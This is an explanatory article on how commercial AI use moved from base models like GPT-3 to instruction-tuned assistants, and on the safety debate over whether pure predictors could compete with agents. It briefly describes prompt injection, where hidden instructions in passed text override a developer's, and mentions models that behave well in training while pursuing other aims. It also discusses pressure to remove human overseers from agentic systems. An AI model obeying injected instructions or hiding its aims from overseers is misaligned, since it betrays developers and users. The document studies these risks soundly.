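# The commercial shift from base language models to instruction-tuned assistants, 2020–2023

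## Base models, assistants and the question of competitiveness

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word in a text is. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to one, GPT-3, in nearly bare form. Customers sent in a text and got back a continuation. By the end of 2023 almost all commercial use had moved to assistants such as ChatGPT, which are language models trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. OpenAI later scheduled the last of its untuned models for withdrawal on 28 September 2026.

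Some writers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, have proposed that a system that only predicts could give people most of what they need and would be competitive enough to deploy. For several years buyers could choose between base models, which are close to such a system, and instruction-tuned assistants. How much their choice counts as evidence about the proposal depends on how the two products work and on what "competitive" means.

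### Predicting the next token

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training sets these numbers using a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. At each step, the model takes a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After a very large number of steps, the result is a base model, which has had no other training. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

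This procedure treats a question like any other text. On a web page, a question may be followed by its answer, but it may also be an exam item, a line in a list of essay topics, or the title of a forum thread that nobody replied to. A good predictor has to spread its probability over the continuations that fit each of these cases.

The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post that announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training. Given the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". GPT-3's output is a reasonable prediction because a page that contains one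 such request could well be a list of them. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave this explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying the model guessed a pattern as though the request were text on "a random webpage".

OpenAI chose that example to advertise the newer product, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed this way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give more examples in the paper behind the post, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When they asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it returned three more story assignments in French. When they asked what a list did in a piece of code, it returned four multiple-choice options without indicating which was right. They chose the prompts, but not the outputs, to make a point, and they noted that GPT-3 did answer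 the code question about half the time.

Later base models behaved in much the same way. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), untuned models tend to respond to a question by repeating it, inventing further questions, adding background, or giving an answer that people find incoherent or unhelpful. OpenAI reported when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 that the base version of that much stronger model still needed careful prompting to answer questions at all.

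Assistants have the opposite problem of responding to a text when the user wants it continued. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) used both base and tuned models to generate continuations of existing English and Czech texts. The base models needed only the opening of each text. Tuned models given the same opening tended to analyse it, summarise it or answer questions about it, so they also needed an explicit request to continue.

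### Steering a base model with its prompt

The tendency that produced the list of requests also lets users control a base model. Because the model continues whatever kind of document it is given, a user can write the start of a document in which the answer would naturally come next. This is called prompting, and it does not change the model's parameters.

The simplest way to get a base model to answer a question is to type "Q:" and the question, then "A:" on the next line. In ordinary documents an answer nearly always follows those marks, so the model is likely to continue with one. Lin and colleagues used a more elaborate template, with headings to mark where the request and the reply begin and end, and found that it reliably drew responses from base models. The end mark matters because a base model may otherwise keep writing after one answer. In one of the samples from Ouyang and colleagues,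 GPT-3 received a joke question about eating socks after meditating. It wrote a different question about socks and answered that, then added and answered another. Lin and colleagues also found that untuned models would answer fluently when the reply already began with just the words "Thank you for asking! The".

Worked examples give the user more control than a format alone. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot prompting and illustrated it with a translation task, which *The Prompt Report* (2024) reprints. The prompt opens with "Translate English to French:", gives pairs such as "sea otter => loutre de mer" and "peppermint => menthe poivrée", and ends with "cheese =>", so the French word for cheese is by far the most plausible next item. A prompt with the instruction but no pairs is zero-shot, and one with a single pair is one-shot. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored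 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score beat the best result from models trained specifically for the task that, like GPT-3, had no documents to consult.

Prompting has drawbacks, however. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once. Someone has to write those examples, and they take up room that the user's own text could fill. OpenAI's customers seem to have adapted to this. The company at first had to ask contractors to write plain instructions for use as training material because, according to Ouyang and colleagues, people did not often send such prompts to the regular GPT-3 models.

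### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on worked examples instead of putting them in the prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the answers they would want to see to a range of requests, some from customers and some they made up themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 further on this material, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The task is still next-token prediction. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) defines the training as making the example response more probable given the instruction. A model with SFT alone therefore predicts what a contractor trying to help would write in response to the request, rather than predicting text from the web at large as the base model does.

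Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on a score instead of example text. Contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict, as a score, how well people would like any answer. The language model then writes answers to further requests, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. After this stage, the model is no longer optimised to produce the most likely text, and it can learn to produce an answer that no contractor would have written, as long as the reward model rates it highly.

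A model that has gone through either or both of these steps is called instruction-tuned, and everything done after the base model is finished is usually called post-training. According to OpenAI, post-training for InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin.

### The competitiveness claim

Safety writers were arguing about predictors well before GPT-3. In a 2011 conversation with the investor Jaan Tallinn (GiveWell, 2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that a computer able to work out the results of different actions could report them instead of acting. His later critique of an early AI safety organisation, excerpted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, used the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better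 than he could but has no goal that it tries to maximise. The hope was that powerful AI could likewise make predictions or answer questions and leave the decisions to people. The essayist Gwern Branwen made an economic case against this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that systems confined to prediction and advice would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act on their own, so the safer kind would lose out to agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a more recent statement of that view from If Anyone Builds It, adds that AI companies are building agents because their users want them.

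Language models made the hope concrete, since base models are trained only to predict the next token. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) developed that hope into a full proposal, with competitiveness as a condition of success. They divided competitiveness into how hard the intended model is to build and whether it could then compete with other AI systems.

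The competitiveness claim is that a pure predictor could do enough of what users want, at a similar cost, for companies to deploy it in place of other systems. Strictly defined, a pure predictor is a base model that users steer by its prompt alone. A broader definition covers any model trained only to make given text, including demonstrations, more probable, which includes models with SFT but excludes those with RLHF. Hubinger and colleagues use a still broader definition. They allow fine-tuning, even by reinforcement learning, as long as the result still amounts to the original predictor under some condition, and they were unsure whether RLHF meets that test.

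Some evidence suggests that post-training largely selects and builds on characters the base model could already produce, rather than replacing them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) pushed the base versions of two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along the internal direction that marks the assistant character in their tuned versions. When the base models then completed sentences such as "My job is to", the completions shifted towards helpful human types. This result concerns only the assistant's persona in two models and doesn't establish whether the tuned model as a whole is still a predictor.

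What a sale shows about demand for pure predictors depends on which sense of the term is used. The first InstructGPT models that OpenAI offered, in January 2021, were fine-tuned only on demonstrations. A customer who switched to one of them from GPT-3 was leaving a pure predictor in the strict sense for a model that was still one in the broad sense. The strict sense has also become harder to apply to newer models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model, but warns that more recent ones, such as Llama, may have been trained on text that other language models wrote. Such a base model could have learned an assistant's style from that text.

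"Competitive" is just as ambiguous. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, looked through a forum for alignment researchers and found that people who used the word usually meant performance, but sometimes meant cost or both. He added a third sense, how soon a system can be ready. For products already on the market, it helps to separate four meanings: capable, cheap, convenient, and preferred by buyers.

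A model is capable if it can do the task under a good prompt, even if that prompt takes a long time to find. It is cheap if it costs little to build and run. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* proposes a rough way to compare running costs, which is to estimate how much extra computing a weaker model needs at the time of use to match a stronger one. If the weaker model has to write two answers every time so that the user can keep the better one, it needs 100% more computing. A base model saves the expense of post-training, but a long prompt full of examples adds to the cost of each request.

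The "alignment tax" in Leike's title is whatever a developer gives up in capability, money or convenience to make a model behave as intended. The term can apply either to tuning a model or to leaving it as a predictor. OpenAI used it for the drop in GPT-3's test scores that tuning caused. Hubinger and colleagues see the predictor as the safer option, so for them the tax is what a developer loses by sticking to prediction.

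Convenience is how little effort it takes to use a model. Leike argued that standard tests measure convenience poorly, and that base models are inconvenient because they are hard to direct. A base model and an assistant could be equal in capability and price, but the base model might need an afternoon of prompt-writing for every new task. If customers then choose the assistant, that shows they value their time, and the base model may still be just as capable.

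Buyers' preferences reflect all of this, along with tone, safety and the seller's default offering. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, reported that OpenAI's reviewers and trial customers much preferred InstructGPT even though it did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic tests. He thought this unsurprising because most businesses need a model to perform well enough, and after that care more about whether they can trust it.

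## How base models left the commercial APIs

OpenAI opened its application programming interface (API) on 11 June 2020. The API let customers' software send text to a language model on OpenAI's computers for the model to continue. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) described a "text in, text out" interface that customers could "program" with a few examples. OpenAI later named this interface the Completions API.

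Customers could choose among four sizes of GPT-3, called ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Davinci, the full-size model, was the most capable and ada was the fastest, according to *GPT-3 models*, a support answer on Microsoft's website. All four were base models, so customers in 2020 had no other kind of OpenAI model to choose. A few months after the launch, OpenAI counted tens of thousands of applications for access to what it called its first commercial product. The applications show that many people wanted to try a base model when nothing else was on offer, but not how well it would have competed with an assistant.

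OpenAI also restricted who could use the models and for what. The API began as a private beta, and customers had to submit each application for review before it went live. OpenAI considered applications especially easy to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, and it suggested limiting topic and length to make them safer. VentureBeat dates GPT-3's general availability to November 2021. Base models remained the default for only about two more months, until OpenAI switched the default to instruction-tuned models.

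### Instruct models become the default

OpenAI released its first instruction-tuned models in beta on the API in January 2021. The main one was davinci-instruct-beta, and curie-instruct-beta was a smaller version. Customers could try them in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing prompts. OpenAI used prompts that customers had typed there to train the later InstructGPT models. These prompts supplied the plain requests that users of the base models had seldom sent.

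For the next year, customers with access to the beta could choose between base and instruct models on the same API. Jan Leike told VentureBeat that about half of the API's traffic went through InstructGPT before it became the default, even though customers had to select it themselves.

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default, but users could still request the base models by name. OpenAI's announcement, which appears in Weights & Biases' *New Versions of GPT-3 and Codex via the OpenAI API*, attributed the change to "overwhelmingly positive feedback". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that "from a simple market perspective" the safer and more aligned models were doing much better. Both statements came from the company selling the models, though the traffic figure gives them some support.

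### Which deployed models used RLHF

OpenAI's announcement and the press coverage both presented InstructGPT as a product of RLHF. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the open research group EleutherAI, told VentureBeat that it was one of the first uses of RLHF in a consumer-facing product. However, OpenAI noted in a footnote to the announcement that the models on the API were updated versions, which it had trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method.

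Many readers missed the footnote, including one who had written a widely discussed essay on "mode collapse", a model's tendency to fall back on the same few outputs. The essay had blamed RLHF for this behaviour in the deployed model text-davinci-002. A correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, reported that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF. The essayist had discussed the supposed effect of RLHF with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had pointed out the mistake.

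OpenAI resolved the question in its "model index for researchers", a web page it has since taken down. The page named the method FeedME and described it as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had scored 7 out of 7. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023) used the index to reconstruct how the main models descended from one another. The table below combines the paper's account with the index.

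| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3, the original base model | None |
| davinci-instruct-beta | davinci | Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | A newer base model, trained on text and code | None |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF |
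| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Optimisation for chat |

The difference between FeedME and RLHF matters for the competitiveness claim. FeedME uses people's ratings only to select finished texts for the training set, and the model then learns to predict those texts token by token. The default models of January 2022 were therefore still pure predictors in the broad sense, as the first instruct models had been. The first model in the table trained with RLHF, text-davinci-003, came later.

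A commenter on the correction asked Leike where the top-rated outputs came from. He answered that they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few if any from base models, but did not specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some of them had gone through RLHF, then text-davinci-002 partly learned to imitate an RLHF model. It would still count as a predictor by its training method, but it could have picked up behaviour that only reinforcement learning had produced, so its training method might not reassure someone who favours predictors on safety grounds.

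The preference results in the paper by Ouyang and colleagues are mainly about RLHF models, but customers who used InstructGPT on the API in 2021 and most of 2022 were using models trained with supervised fine-tuning or FeedME. These customers' choices therefore can't confirm that buyers wanted RLHF in particular.

The names also obscured which models shared a base. In spring 2022 OpenAI was still calling its latest releases new versions of GPT-3. Only when the model index appeared did outsiders learn the name GPT-3.5 and that text-davinci-002 had a different base from text-davinci-001. A customer who got better results after switching from davinci to text-davinci-002 was benefiting from a newer base model as well as the tuning. A fair test of the tuning would have compared text-davinci-002 with code-davinci-002, but OpenAI sold code-davinci-002 as part of Codex, its line of models for programmers,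 so someone looking for a model to write ordinary text had little reason to try it.

### ChatGPT and the chat interface

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research release". People used it mainly through its web page until the following March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its ChatGPT and Whisper models available via cloud APIs* (2023). On 1 March 2023 OpenAI began selling the same model to developers as gpt-3.5-turbo, through a new interface that became the Chat Completions API.

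The customer now sent a list of messages, each labelled with its sender, instead of a single free text. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explains that the company's software then turned the list into a single sequence of tokens, in a format called Chat Markup Language. The model was therefore still continuing a text, but the customer no longer wrote all of it. This made the interface less suited to techniques that depend on controlling the whole document, such as starting a web page or a list for the model to complete.

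OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo for many uses besides chatbots, at a tenth of the price of its earlier GPT-3.5 models. It reported that early testers had moved over from text-davinci-003 with only small changes to their prompts. Those testers were switching from one instruction-tuned model to another. Other early customers were building new products. The study app Quizlet, which had used GPT-3 for three years for vocabulary learning and practice tests, introduced a conversational tutor called Q-Chat. Some of the growth in chat models probably came from products like this, which companies had not tried to build on a base model, rather than from customers abandoning base models.

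GPT-4 followed in the same month. OpenAI described how the model's base version behaved but never put that version on general sale. The only base models in *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of withdrawn models, are the GPT-3 family, code-davinci-002 and the two later replacements. The list includes names such as "gpt-4-completions", but OpenAI gives them as aliases for its ordinary tuned GPT-4.

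From March 2023, OpenAI's customers could no longer choose between similar base and tuned models. The company's most capable model, GPT-4, was available only in its tuned version, and the remaining base models were older and weaker. A customer's choice of GPT-4 over davinci therefore reflects several years of progress in the underlying models as well as the appeal of tuning.

### The notice of July 2023

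On 6 July 2023 OpenAI opened GPT-4 to all paying API customers and, in the same post, announced that it would retire twelve older text models on 4 January 2024. Only four of the twelve were base models: ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The other eight, from the early instruct betas to text-davinci-003, were instruction-tuned. OpenAI also announced the retirement of sixteen embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison, so the base models were retired as part of a wider removal of older models.

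OpenAI planned to replace its old base models with new ones. Users of ada and babbage would get babbage-002, and users of curie and davinci would get davinci-002. OpenAI promised to automatically switch applications that used the old base models' names. Customers using the eight tuned models had to switch their applications themselves to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had trained in a similar way to text-davinci-003. OpenAI later added code-davinci-002 to its list of base models with the same retirement date, even though it had already withdrawn the model from the Codex line in March 2023. For this base model, it recommended a tuned replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

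The change was harder for customers who had fine-tuned one of the old models on their own data. Their custom versions would stop working on the same day, and they would have to fine-tune babbage-002, davinci-002 or a newer chat model to replace them. OpenAI acknowledged that this would be challenging and promised support.

OpenAI's decision to label the Completions API "legacy" mattered more for the future of base models. The API would remain accessible, but OpenAI had no plans to publicly release new models for it. OpenAI sold its base models through this API, so davinci-002 and babbage-002 were likely to be its last base models. The company wrote that it envisioned "a future where chat-based models can support any use case". By then, the Chat Completions API accounted for 97% of OpenAI's API GPT usage.

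One of OpenAI's reasons for the change was quality. It said it had learned that it could "often provide better results with a more structured prompt interface", and that chat models could handle conversation and the vast majority of earlier uses. It published no test results with the statement. The claim also concerns both the interface and the model, because labelled messages are useful only if the model has learned to use the labels.

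Another reason was security. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an application passes to the model, hoping the model will follow them instead of the developer's. A free-text prompt combines the developer's instructions and the user's text in one string, and OpenAI argued that putting them in separate messages would lower the risk. Base models are at a disadvantage in products because a model trained only to predict text has no built-in tendency to give the developer's words more authority than anyone else's.

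The remaining reason was that OpenAI wanted to use its computing capacity more efficiently. Keeping a dozen old models available ties up hardware that could serve newer ones. This applies to instruction-tuned models as well as base models, which explains why OpenAI retired text-davinci-003 at the same time as davinci.

OpenAI argued mostly from convenience and cost, and none of its reasons was that base models lacked ability. It also admitted that the chat interface did not yet return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it produced, and that its models could be too chatty for tasks that needed only a short completion. OpenAI said it was working on both problems, which suggests that some customers still had good reasons to use the older interface.

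### The end of davinci-002 and babbage-002

OpenAI continued to sell base models after January 2024 through the two replacements, but did little to promote them. On its documentation page for *davinci-002*, OpenAI rated the model's intelligence as "low" and advised most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead. The model's knowledge ended in September 2021. It also lacked function calling, which lets a model request actions from other software, and structured outputs, which make it answer in a fixed format. Customers who wanted an untuned model had to do without these features, so those who decided against davinci-002 may have had reasons other than its being a base model.

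Some customers had a reason to keep davinci-002 because it supported fine-tuning. OpenAI removed that option in stages. On 29 August 2024 it told developers that they could not start new fine-tuning runs on either model from 28 October, and recommended GPT-4o mini, a tuned model, instead. Customers could keep using the versions they had already trained.

The final notice came on 26 September 2025. OpenAI announced that it would shut down davinci-002 and babbage-002 on 28 September 2026, along with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and an old version of gpt-3.5-turbo. It cited declining usage and a wish to make its models more reliable to access. <br>

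OpenAI was partly responsible for the usage figures behind that explanation, since it had ended new fine-tuning eleven months earlier and had long steered customers elsewhere. This time, both recommended replacements, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, were tuned models, so customers had no base model to move to.

In April 2026 OpenAI scheduled customers' fine-tuned versions of the two models to shut down slightly later, on 23 October 2026. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI's page of upcoming shutdowns no longer listed davinci-002 or babbage-002. This is consistent with both models going offline on schedule, but the evidence is indirect because the page no longer records past shutdowns.

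### Other sellers

Microsoft sold the same models through its Azure cloud service but retired them on its own schedule. It retired the four original base models on 14 June 2024, five months after OpenAI did, and davinci-002 and babbage-002 on 27 January 2025, twenty months before OpenAI's date. Microsoft suggested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a replacement for text-davinci-003 and the other instruct models, but it suggested no replacement for the six general-purpose base models.

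Among OpenAI's competitors, AI21 Labs and Cohere also first sold base models, in 2021, and added instruction-tuned ones later. Google and Anthropic entered this market in 2023, after ChatGPT, and sold tuned models from the start. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, in its catalogue of the models it tests, describes Anthropic's 2023 models Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 as trained with both RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method that combines supervised training with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's customers could not buy an untuned Claude, so their purchases are not evidence of whether they would have wanted one.

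## The argument that a pure predictor could compete

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT launched, Hubinger and colleagues made the fullest case that a pure predictor could compete. Their main interest was safety, and they hoped to use a language model to predict what human researchers would write, especially about how to make later, more powerful AI systems safe. Such a model would reduce the danger from AI only if developers used it in place of riskier systems, so Hubinger and colleagues devoted a section of their paper to whether it could compete.

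Hubinger and colleagues use conditioning, which means giving a model an observation and having it predict what else one would observe. The simplest way to do this is with a prompt. If a prompt describes a researcher starting a project and the model has to predict the results a year later, a good enough predictor has to estimate what the researcher did during that year. The set of predictions that follows from an observation is called a conditional of the model, and Hubinger and colleagues count some fine-tuned models as conditionals too.

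### Two tests of competitiveness

A proposal lacks implementation competitiveness if the model it calls for is significantly harder to get than the alternatives, for example because it needs far more computing power or data. It lacks performance competitiveness if other AI systems easily outcompete the model once developers have it.

Implementation competitiveness is mostly about cost, and performance competitiveness is mostly about capability. Neither test directly covers convenience, although Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that restricting people to carefully written, safe prompts would be more cumbersome than letting them use a model freely.

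### The premises

Hubinger and colleagues do not number their premises, but their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Pre-training, the original training on next-token prediction, produces most of what a language model can do. Their evidence is that developers spend the vast majority of their computing power on it. OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT fit this, and a developer that spent as much on later training as on pre-training would be a counterexample. Spending is only indirect evidence about ability, however, because a small amount of well-chosen training could add a lot. A model that gained most of its skill at hard tasks after pre-training would count more heavily against the premise.

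2. Fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities that the base model already has. Hubinger and colleagues call this a guess. It gains support if a base model can solve the same problems as its tuned version when it gets a good prompt or many attempts. It loses support if the tuned version reliably solves problems that the base model fails under every prompt anyone tries.

3. A fine-tuned model, even one trained with RLHF, may amount to a conditional of the original predictor. Finding a prompt that makes the base model give the tuned model's answers, with about the same probabilities, would be good evidence for this. Evidence against it would be a tuned model that regularly gives answers the base model treats as extremely unlikely, whatever the prompt.

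4. Careful conditioning can therefore reach almost any ability the model has. The natural test is to compare an assistant with its own base model, using prompts that people understand and could write in a reasonable time. If the two do equally well on ordinary tasks, the premise holds up. A gap that remains after serious work on the prompts would count against it.

If all this is right, a developer has most of the model they want when pre-training ends and gives up little by keeping it a predictor. If they use only prompts, the argument doesn't depend on RLHF being a form of conditioning. But prompts alone must then produce the behavior they want. Hubinger and colleagues require less of prompts, since they also allow fine-tuning.

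The idea that RLHF could be conditioning has a mathematical basis. Let p(x) be the starting model's probability for an answer x, r(x) the reward model's score for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, training that maximises reward minus this penalty produces a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x)/β). Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence has the same form, since it multiplies a prior probability by a factor for how well each possibility fits the evidence. The ideal RLHF model therefore behaves like the starting model updated on the evidence that people would rate the answer highly.

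The strength of the penalty, β, affects how much the original prediction still matters. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 7 when β is 1, and by nearly 500 million when β is 0.1, which leaves the original prediction hardly mattering. Real training also stops short of the ideal solution, and InstructGPT's started from a model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on demonstrations. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that they did not understand when RLHF acts as conditioning and when it does "something more complicated".

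They also informally compared a base model with tuned ones. They reported that it seemed harder to get a real attempt at a full solution to the alignment problem from base davinci than from InstructGPT models. Presenting the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, did not seem to work for base davinci. The comparison rests on a few prompts, and the paper counts text-davinci-002, which has a newer base than davinci, among the InstructGPT models. It is still awkward for the argument, because they had thought hard about conditioning and were trying it on the task they cared about most.

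Hubinger and colleagues knew that a base model may treat a request as part of a longer prompt and write more of the prompt, as GPT-3 did when asked to explain the moon landing. They saw this as a general obstacle to making language models useful, which companies would have to overcome for commercial reasons anyway. OpenAI responded by selling fine-tuned models. If a fine-tuned model is still the predictor conditioned on something, this supports their argument that a pure predictor could compete. Otherwise, it suggests that companies solved the problem by abandoning prediction.

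### Limits that Hubinger and colleagues concede

A pure predictor may be safe only when it predicts what humans would write. An exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 would most likely have come from top human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. Similarly, if a prompt calls for work beyond human ability, a good predictor will infer that the author is an AI and predict what that AI would write. If the imagined AI has harmful aims, the output could be dangerous.

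Hubinger and colleagues therefore limit the approach to what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Above that level, they expect other systems to outcompete it. They hope the first models able to transform society will fall below this limit and can help make their successors safe. GPT-3 and InstructGPT were both far below the limit, so it can't explain why customers moved from one to the other.

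A model predicting a helpful human assistant will claim to be human if a user asks, which is a more immediate commercial problem. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this would confuse people and note that the proposed EU AI Act included a ban on hidden impersonation. They suggest either predicting a human who is pretending to be an AI or having a second model rewrite the answers so that they no longer claim a human author. Either remedy might need such a strange prompt that the model starts to predict an AI instead of a human.

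Hubinger and colleagues worried more about step-by-step reasoning. Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, and they thought any competitive use of a predictor would need this. A model that imitates people will divide a problem into steps that suit a person, but its strengths are different, so it might do better with other steps. They considered predicting people whose strengths resemble the model's, but such a person would look suspiciously like an AI to the predictor. They called this a serious problem overall. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lets a model find the steps that suit it, so results from that kind of training are direct evidence of how much performance is lost by restricting a model to prediction.

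Other drawbacks seemed manageable to them. Next-token training makes a model use some of its capacity on trivial details, such as which synonym a writer will choose, but a prompt can set the style and format in advance. They also cited early work on forecasting world events, in which models like GPT-2 did clearly worse than the combined judgement of human experts. They took this only as a sign that the approach was possible.

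Their most important concession is that if fine-tuning with RLHF turns a model into something other than a predictor, none of their methods for keeping predictors safe would apply to it. Developers who wanted to use those methods would have to stop fine-tuning or substantially change how they do it. The proposal would then lose much of its appeal, which was that developers were already building the right kind of model.

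### The pressure to build agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic and a technical reason to expect agents to outcompete tools that only predict or advise. The economic reason is that people slow things down. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed unless the operator removes the overseer. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, Branwen dates this change to around 2007, when the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games.

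The technical reason is that the ability to act also helps a system learn and predict. Researchers who check an experiment's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the planned sample. An AI system can similarly save effort by choosing which data to study or how long to work on a question. Branwen adds that an agent can always decline to act and work as a tool does, so it should never perform worse than a tool, as long as it has enough data to learn when acting helps.

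Hubinger and colleagues offer a partial answer, arguing that a predictor can supply plans up to the level of the most capable human groups by predicting people who plan. A good predictor would also have to manage its own attention and computation, since it can't model the whole world in equal detail. They accept that this makes it an optimiser internally, which brings its own safety problems. Branwen had come to a related worry after seeing how well GPT-3 imitated agents when it had been trained only on prediction. He began to take more seriously the idea that a tool could develop dangerous planning inside it.

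The economic pressure is harder to answer. *The Case for Predictive Models*, a defence of the approach from about a year after the paper, argues that predictors will be competitive because pre-trained language models were then at the cutting edge. It also argues that any agent that chooses actions by their consequences must contain a predictor, which developers could extract. But a developer could also turn a predictor into an agent by adding software that proposes actions and evaluates the predicted results. Very powerful predictors and very powerful agents would therefore become available at the same time, and the plan would depend on the first company to get there choosing the predictor. The post calls the possibility that companies won't use predictors perhaps the largest risk to the whole plan.

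On this view, much of what Branwen says about demand is right, but predictors can be just as capable. Sales between 2020 and 2023 are weak evidence either way. GPT-3 and InstructGPT were both tools in Branwen's sense, because they returned text and left any action to the customer. Customers who switched to InstructGPT chose a tool that was easier to use.

### Searching for prompts

A commenter on *The Case for Predictive Models* doubted that prompting keeps its safety advantage in practice. Conditioning is supposed to be safer than RLHF because the developer knows which observation the model is taking as given. But people usually find a good prompt by changing it until the output improves, so they end up with one that works for reasons they don't understand. The commenter thought this left them in the same position as with reinforcement learning, which also selects for results.

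The commenter doubted that prompts people can understand would compete with RLHF or supervised fine-tuning. If such prompts can't compete, a developer who insists on them has to wait for a more powerful model to do the same useful work. Suppose a fully tuned model could make safety research ten times faster, but a prompted predictor could do so only two model generations later. The later model would be much smarter and so, the commenter argued, much riskier.

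A reply in defence of the approach agreed with most of this for current models, but argued that companies will build the larger models anyway and that RLHF will then become riskier, because more capable models are more likely to behave well in training while having other aims. The case for conditioning therefore depends on future dangers, and anyone who adopted it early would face its drawbacks before seeing the benefit.

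The strength of the objection depends on how much people search for prompts. A customer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the best one is optimising far less than a training run that repeatedly adjusts billions of parameters. An automated search through many thousands of prompts is closer to training. If an experiment finds that a base model matches an assistant only after a long search for the right prompt, it shows that the model had the ability, but not that a prompt people understand would have been enough. The safety argument requires prompts that people understand.

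### Christiano on the value of RLHF

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his RLHF work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Some people in AI safety thought this work had made AI more profitable and so sped up dangerous progress. He replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought others would have developed it by then.

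Imitation learning here includes supervised fine-tuning, so it produces pure predictors in the broad sense. If Christiano was right, such predictors were nearly competitive with RLHF models in early 2023, even though customers had largely stopped using prompted base models. The commercial shift would then be evidence against relying on prompts alone, but little evidence against the broader claim that pure predictors could compete.

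A commenter named Oliver found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT, which he said differed little from GPT-3 except for RLHF. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano answered that the underlying models had also improved significantly since GPT-3. He had seen comparisons suggesting that moving from the supervised text-davinci-002 to the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 had "real but modest effects". He attributed more of ChatGPT's impact to its training as a conversational assistant for ordinary users, how easy it was to try, and the public's surprise at how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

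Oliver and Christiano largely settled the argument about money. Once Oliver explained that he was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200–500 billion, Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of that size. They still disagreed about whether supervised training could have produced an equally good product. Oliver thought it would have been much harder to write enough good examples and to control details such as whether the chatbot made controversial statements.

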